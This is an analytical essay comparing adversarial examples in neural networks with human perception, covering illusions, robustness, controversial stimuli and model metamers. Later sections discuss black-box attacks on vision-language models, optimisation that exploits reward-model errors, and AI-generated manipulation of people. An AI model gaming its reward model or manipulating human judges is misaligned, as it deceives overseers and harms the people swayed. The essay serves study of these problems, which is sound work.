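The checker-shadow picture has a good claim to be an adversarial example by the definition that Elsayed and colleagues used. Adelson designed it, and a light meter can show that people are wrong to see its two greys as different. The correct answers for the 2018 pictures depended more on human judgement. The illusion also persists however long people look at it, even when they know the answer.

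Optical illusions resemble network errors in that both are systematic and can arise from assumptions that suit ordinary pictures. But most well-known illusions concern brightness, size or motion, and few make people mistake one object for another, such as a cat for a dog. People discovered or drew them without using an algorithm to search for the smallest change to a photograph that would cause an error. Illusions such as the checker-shadow picture also still work when enlarged or tilted, while Zhou and Firestone note that a small rotation or rescaling usually undoes a perturbation like the one that makes a network label a panda a "gibbon".

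Elsayed and colleagues draw part of this contrast themselves. In their introduction, they set illusions aside because these generally don't resemble small perturbations of natural pictures and don't come from optimization. A few paragraphs later, they describe their own result as "a new class of illusions" that people and networks share. The phrase fits in that the pictures mislead people systematically, but most of their effect disappeared when people looked longer, whereas an illusion persists.

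*Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite, that the two are the same. An out-of-distribution error is a mistake on an input unlike those a system learned from. According to the post, the visual cortex learns from ordinary scenes to compress what the eye receives into a summary of objects, and an illusion exploits the assumptions behind that compression.

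A commenter who liked the idea raised several difficulties. Attackers can push a network towards seemingly any wrong label, while illusions produce a small set of errors that are easy to understand. People notice most illusions, but some adversarial inputs are very hard to detect. Illusions also seem easier to list, whereas a slightly harder class of attack turns up whenever engineers deal with the last one. The post's author answered that many illusions work on only some people, much as many attacks work on only one network, and argued that an illusion is as widespread as the experience behind it. Nearly everyone has seen shadows, so the checker-shadow picture should work on nearly everyone, but the illusion in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line varies between cultures.

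That answer suggests a problem with the post's title. A shadow on a checkerboard is an ordinary scene. People misjudge the greys because the picture closely resembles what they have learned from, and they apply a rule that suits it. The author partly concedes this by noting that "are A and B the same colour?" has two right answers, yes for the flat image and no for the scene it depicts. Other illusions, such as Pepper's ghost, fit the title better. In this stage trick, a reflection in a hidden sheet of glass makes viewers see a transparent figure where nobody is standing, and few viewers have much experience with hidden glass.

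Zhou and Firestone prefer the comparison with a cloud, which can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. People make these two judgements separately, which a classifier that must output a label cannot do. The comparison fits the fooling images and the later experiments in which people with unlimited time found one omelette slightly more cat-like than another. It fits the hurried viewers in the 2018 experiment less well, because some of them may really have thought they saw a dog.

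If illusions come from sensible assumptions about scenes, a network that shares them may be making similar assumptions, while a network that reports squares A and B as equal may only be reading pixel values. Dujmović and colleagues expect that networks that relied on the features people use, such as shape and the relations between parts, would resist bizarre attacks and also show human illusions. Firestone cites 2019 work by Ward in which convolutional networks showed some illusions but not others. Ward cautioned that a network may "misunderstand" the task, since training it to name objects does not train it to report brightness or length the way a person would. Those networks are several generations old and could not take questions in words. Researchers can ask a current model that accepts pictures and text about the light and the paint separately, though it may recognize a famous illusion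 and repeat the textbook answer. A fair test would need new pictures, including some that look like the illusion but have squares that really do differ.

### Weak points that nobody can reach

These comparisons of people and networks use pictures that researchers made for networks, or illusions that people happened to find. Kriegeskorte's suggestion of hidden weak points is therefore still open, and it is the best reply to the claim that human errors differ in kind. Borji's results show how much access to a system's weights can matter. On larger photographs, his second network would have looked nearly immune to the attack without that access. The monkey recordings also suggest this, since the smallest perturbations became more effective as the substitute model improved.

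Even if a full-access attack on a person worked, it wouldn't show that people and networks share their errors. The pictures that fooled that person would probably differ from the ones that fool AlexNet, and might fool nobody else. Human and network errors would then be the same in kind, in that a tiny designed change could flip an answer, but they would still not be the same errors. So far, these hidden weak points in people are only a possibility. People's resistance to attacks designed for networks is compatible with such weak points but isn't evidence for them.

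One experiment has taken a small step towards designing adversarial images for individual people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten-looking digits that fall between two numerals, such as 3 and 7, and collected answers from 246 people on nearly 20,000 of them. They trained networks to predict the group's answers, then adjusted a copy for each person. The adjustment improved predictions for 241 of the 246, by about 5 percentage points on average.

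They then tested 18 new people in the laboratory, arranged in 18 pairs so that each person was in two. After each participant had judged about 500 digits, the team fitted a network to that person's answers. For each pair, they made new digits that one person's network classified as, say, 3 and the other's as 7. With these digits, one member of the pair answered 3 and the other 7 about 3 percentage points more often than with the digits from the first round. When the pair did split this way, each person gave the answer meant for them about 12 percentage points more often.

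So people differ in stable ways, and a few hundred button presses are enough to exploit some of the difference. We would expect this if each person had their own weak points, but the pictures do not show any. The digits were ambiguous by design, so neither answer was a mistake, and the team fitted its networks to people's choices, without brain measurements.

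## Whether a model must be as robust as people to share their concepts

If people may have weak points of their own, it is less clear that a network's weak points show it lacks human concepts. Many researchers think they do show something of the kind. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, take adversarial examples as a sign of "fundamental differences in their functioning compared to humans". Applied to concepts, the argument has three steps:

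1. Anyone who has our concept of a cat sorts pictures into cats and other things roughly as we do.
2. A network that calls a cat a clock after a barely noticeable change does not sort pictures roughly as we do.
3. So the network does not have our concept of a cat.

Small perturbations still fool the vision-language models of 2026, which take both pictures and text. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 60% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

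The weak point in the argument is the word "roughly". Someone who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk still has the concept of a dog, so the first step has to allow some errors. The dispute is about how many errors to allow and on which pictures.

### Three replies

One reply is that perturbations sway people too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. The reply defeats only the strict claim that any sensitivity to perturbations rules out having a concept, since people would then lack the concept too. In the paired-picture experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, two-step perturbations shifted people's choices by only two points and a network's by far more, so the second step of the argument still holds.

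Another reply is that the network has noticed something real. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any number computed from a picture x, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. So a useful feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is non-robust if an attacker who may add any small perturbation δ can reverse this:

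E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both predictive and easy to disrupt. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average one grey level brighter in cat pictures than in dog pictures, and varies independently by about 20 levels from picture to picture. A single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But the total brightness of all the pixels is on average 10,000 levels higher for cats, with a standard deviation of only 20 × √10,000 = 2,000, so a classifier that uses the total is right more than 99% of the time. Darkening every pixel by one level, a change nobody would see, still turns a typical cat total into a typical dog total.

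Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks rely on such features. They took a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, perturbed each one towards another class, and relabelled it as that class, so the whole set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the new classes at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harder version, they used the same wrong class for every picture of a given class, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still got 43.7% right, which it could only have done by learning from the perturbations.

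This doesn't explain every adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues distinguish attacks on real features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular network. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points. If a perturbed picture also changes the copies' answers, it probably exploits something in the data. They also made pictures designed to fool one network but not its copies, then applied small random rotations, crops and colour changes. The attacked network went back to the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas pictures from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label 95% of the time. If a blind spot disappears when the picture is tilted and an identically trained copy doesn't have it, it is poor evidence about what either network has learned about cats.

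The attacks on real features are more informative, but they don't clearly support the view that the network shares our concepts. A person who recognises nightingales by song and one who recognises them by plumage can share the concept of a nightingale, because each would accept the other's evidence. If the song turns out to come from a loudspeaker, the listener withdraws the claim. But a classifier shown a cat with a faint pattern that indicates a clock labels the image "clock", even though the cat's ears and whiskers are still visible.

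It is an open question whether people would accept the network's evidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use the network's features in our own categories if we could recognise them. The answer may depend on the feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that are closely connected to meaningful ones from patterns that are only artefacts of a dataset. People would have no reason to accept an artefact as evidence of a cat, but they might accept a pattern connected to meaningful ones, and it would be less surprising if such patterns also swayed them a little.

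The last reply is Firestone's distinction between what a system does and what it knows. People see less fine detail than a network receives, so some of their robustness could come from coarser eyesight rather than a better understanding of cats. Researchers have since applied the distinction to language models, for example in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

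But the distinction can also confirm a difference. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Researchers raised him among people and taught him sign language, in case chimpanzees couldn't speak only because they lacked the vocal tract for it. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees and people really do differ in their ability to learn language. An equivalent test for networks would give them and people the same options, on pictures where eyesight isn't the obstacle, and see if they still disagree.

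### Does robustness bring human categories?

If fragility is evidence that a network doesn't share human concepts, a robust network might be expected to share them. Some evidence supports this. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from adversarially trained networks change people's answers far more than those from standard networks. In monkey recordings by Guo and colleagues, neurons were about as robust as the units of adversarially trained networks.

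Brain scans offer indirect support. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing scans of four people who had all seen the same 1,000 photographs. They studied the three brain areas that respond most strongly to faces, to bodies and to places. For each of 14 existing networks, and for versions of ResNet50 with different amounts of adversarial training, they fitted linear models that predicted an area's response from the network's internal activity. The networks predicted the scans about equally well. They then searched for perturbations with an L2 size of 5 that would change each prediction as much as possible. A pilot test suggested that people could not detect perturbations of this size. The standard networks' predictions changed greatly, while the robust networks' predictions changed much less.

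With larger perturbations from the robust networks, raising the predicted response of the face area made a picture more face-like, and raising the predicted response of the place area turned people into background scenery. However, nobody scanned people while they looked at the altered pictures. The study assumes that a brain area would not react strongly to a change the person can't see. This is plausible, but these scans can't test it.

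Sharing a concept with people requires more than steadiness under small changes, because a network can also ignore differences that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested for this with "model metamers", which they made by adjusting random noise until one stage of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a real photograph. Every later stage then responds the same way too, so the network gives both pictures the same label. People were asked to sort the metamers into 16 categories. They did little better than chance on metamers made from the late stages of standard networks, and many of those pictures looked like noise.

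Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in every network the team tried, whereas training with random noise of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still much harder to recognise than natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant). Borji similarly found that adversarial training did nothing to prevent his large perturbations that leave the label unchanged.

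### Pictures chosen to split the networks

The most direct test comes from Reznik and colleagues, who compared four leading adversarially trained classifiers with 60 people. They used controversial stimuli, pictures made so that two networks confidently disagree. For networks 1 and 2 and two different classes A and B, they searched for a picture x that minimises

−log P₁(A | x) − log P₂(B | x)

The sum is near zero only when network 1 classifies the image as A with very high confidence and network 2 classifies it as B with very high confidence. Earlier work had searched over individual pixels, and when both networks were robust, the resulting images were often unrecognisable. Using such images would have reopened the dispute over fooling images, which concerns how much can be learned from a forced label for a meaningless picture. Reznik and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm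 to search over the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates object-like pictures.

The team used eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Ten people judged each picture with no time limit, choosing between the two classes and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The team scored each network on the same choice by checking which of the two classes it rated higher.

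| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A network that the picture was aimed at | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the same four networks, on pictures aimed at the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on all the pictures | 67.3% on average |
| Another person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

Vague pictures alone do not explain why the networks and people disagreed. When all ten people gave the same answer, the targeted networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among other viewers matched theirs more than 92% of the time.

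The experiment's design partly explains the result at chance. The two targeted networks always give opposite answers, so each choice a person makes matches exactly one of them, and the four networks' scores must average about 50%. But individual networks can score higher or lower. If one network had drawn its boundaries where people do, people would have agreed with it in most of its disagreements with the others. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, with realistic variation added. That network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, even on pictures aimed at it.

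So the chance scores show that none of the four reliably predicted people's judgements when the networks disagreed. They don't show how far the four are from people overall, because four networks equally close to human judgement would also score at chance. The 17 other networks are more useful here, since the team did not use them to make the pictures. Their agreement with people was 14 points lower than one person's agreement with another. They also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't seem to share a single non-human way of sorting these pictures. The more robust networks among them were no closer to people than the rest.

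That comparison isn't quite fair, because the team searched for pictures that networks disagree about, but nobody did the same for people. Reznik and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether individual people have similar weak points. They also note that all the networks were defended against one kind of perturbation, an L∞ limit of four steps, and that the team had only one trained copy of each. Another limit they give is that others had trained the networks, so the team couldn't isolate the effect of design or training method. They suggest that classifiers built on image generators might do better, which nobody has yet tested at this scale.

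### When something searches for the errors

These results suggest that a network's agreement with people depends on the input. Good classifiers mostly agree with people on ordinary photographs, and adversarial training preserves much of that agreement on slightly altered versions of them. The agreement can disappear on images found by searching for disagreement, and good scores on the first two kinds of image do little to predict this.

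That may not matter for many uses. A program that sorts holiday photographs, for example, will rarely be given a picture designed to fool it. It matters much more when another system is trained to score well on the learned concept. Developers often train a reward model to predict which outputs people would approve of, then train a second system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The second stage is a search for high scores, so any output that the reward model overrates counts as a success.

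Suppose the score is S = V + e, where V is what people would really think of an output and e is the reward model's error. If V and e are independent, average zero and follow bell curves with variances σ² and τ², then the expected error in an output with score s is

E[ e | S = s ] = s · τ² / (σ² + τ²)

With σ² = 9 and τ² = 1, a tenth of any high score is error, which is tolerable. But those variances describe ordinary outputs, and a strong search moves to unusual ones, where the errors may be much larger. For example, the four classifiers agreed with people on about two-thirds of the pictures aimed at other networks, but on half of those aimed at the classifiers themselves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a corresponding pattern for text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and optimised against smaller models that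 imitated it. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

### Alien concepts or converging ones

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how much adversarial examples imply about a model's concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), expects advanced systems to think in concepts very different from ours. Adversarial examples seem to support him. Ilyas and colleagues reach the related conclusion that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. An engineer who found a unit that seemed to stand for "cat" could be wrong about what it responds to.

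John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), points the other way. It holds that very different minds will settle on much the same high-level concepts, because only a small part of the information about any object matters at a distance from it. This fits the findings that perturbations transfer between networks of different designs and nudge people in the same direction. But Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features, so networks could converge with each other without converging on human concepts. The 67.2% agreement between robust networks also fits the hypothesis poorly. A defender could answer that faint pixel patterns are the kind of detail that gets lost at a distance, and that a classifier trained on labelled snapshots has little reason to ignore them.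 That is a fair answer, but it makes image classifiers weak evidence for the hypothesis as well as against it.

Alex Turner raises a different objection in a series of posts that includes *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). He argues that values can guide behaviour well without withstanding every possible input. A child who cares about how highly his mother would rate his plans has a reason to look for plans that would fool her, but a child who cares about working hard does not, even if his idea of hard work has odd gaps. On this view, worst-case robustness is needed only if we make the mistake of building a system that searches for whatever its evaluator rates highest.

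Turner's argument seems right about people, who mostly don't look for situations that would confuse their own values. Whether it helps with AI depends on how developers train the system. If they use a reward model, the training process searches for high ratings regardless of what values the finished system has. The argument is a reason to avoid that set-up or limit the search, but the reward model's errors can still do harm while the search is running.

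### Could the human judges be manipulated?

Replacing the reward model with people would not entirely remove the problem, because a system can also search for things that sway people. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, and so affect an election. Veerabadran and colleagues add that even a weak effect on each viewer could be reliable across a population, and that software can produce the altered pictures automatically.

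In a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both papers, names targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He mostly means video, sound and text that a system generates for one person from a record of their online behaviour. He cites adversarial pictures as evidence that such precise control of a neural system is possible. He showed the audience two altered versions of a picture with no cat in it and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the version perturbed towards "cat".

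The experiments support only a small part of this fear. A two-point shift in choices between two nearly identical pictures is far from changing a vote. Veerabadran and colleagues say they did not test practical consequences and that it remains open whether an attack could target a quality such as trustworthiness. But a system that learned from people's own reactions would not need transfer from networks, and these experiments don't show how much stronger its effects would be.
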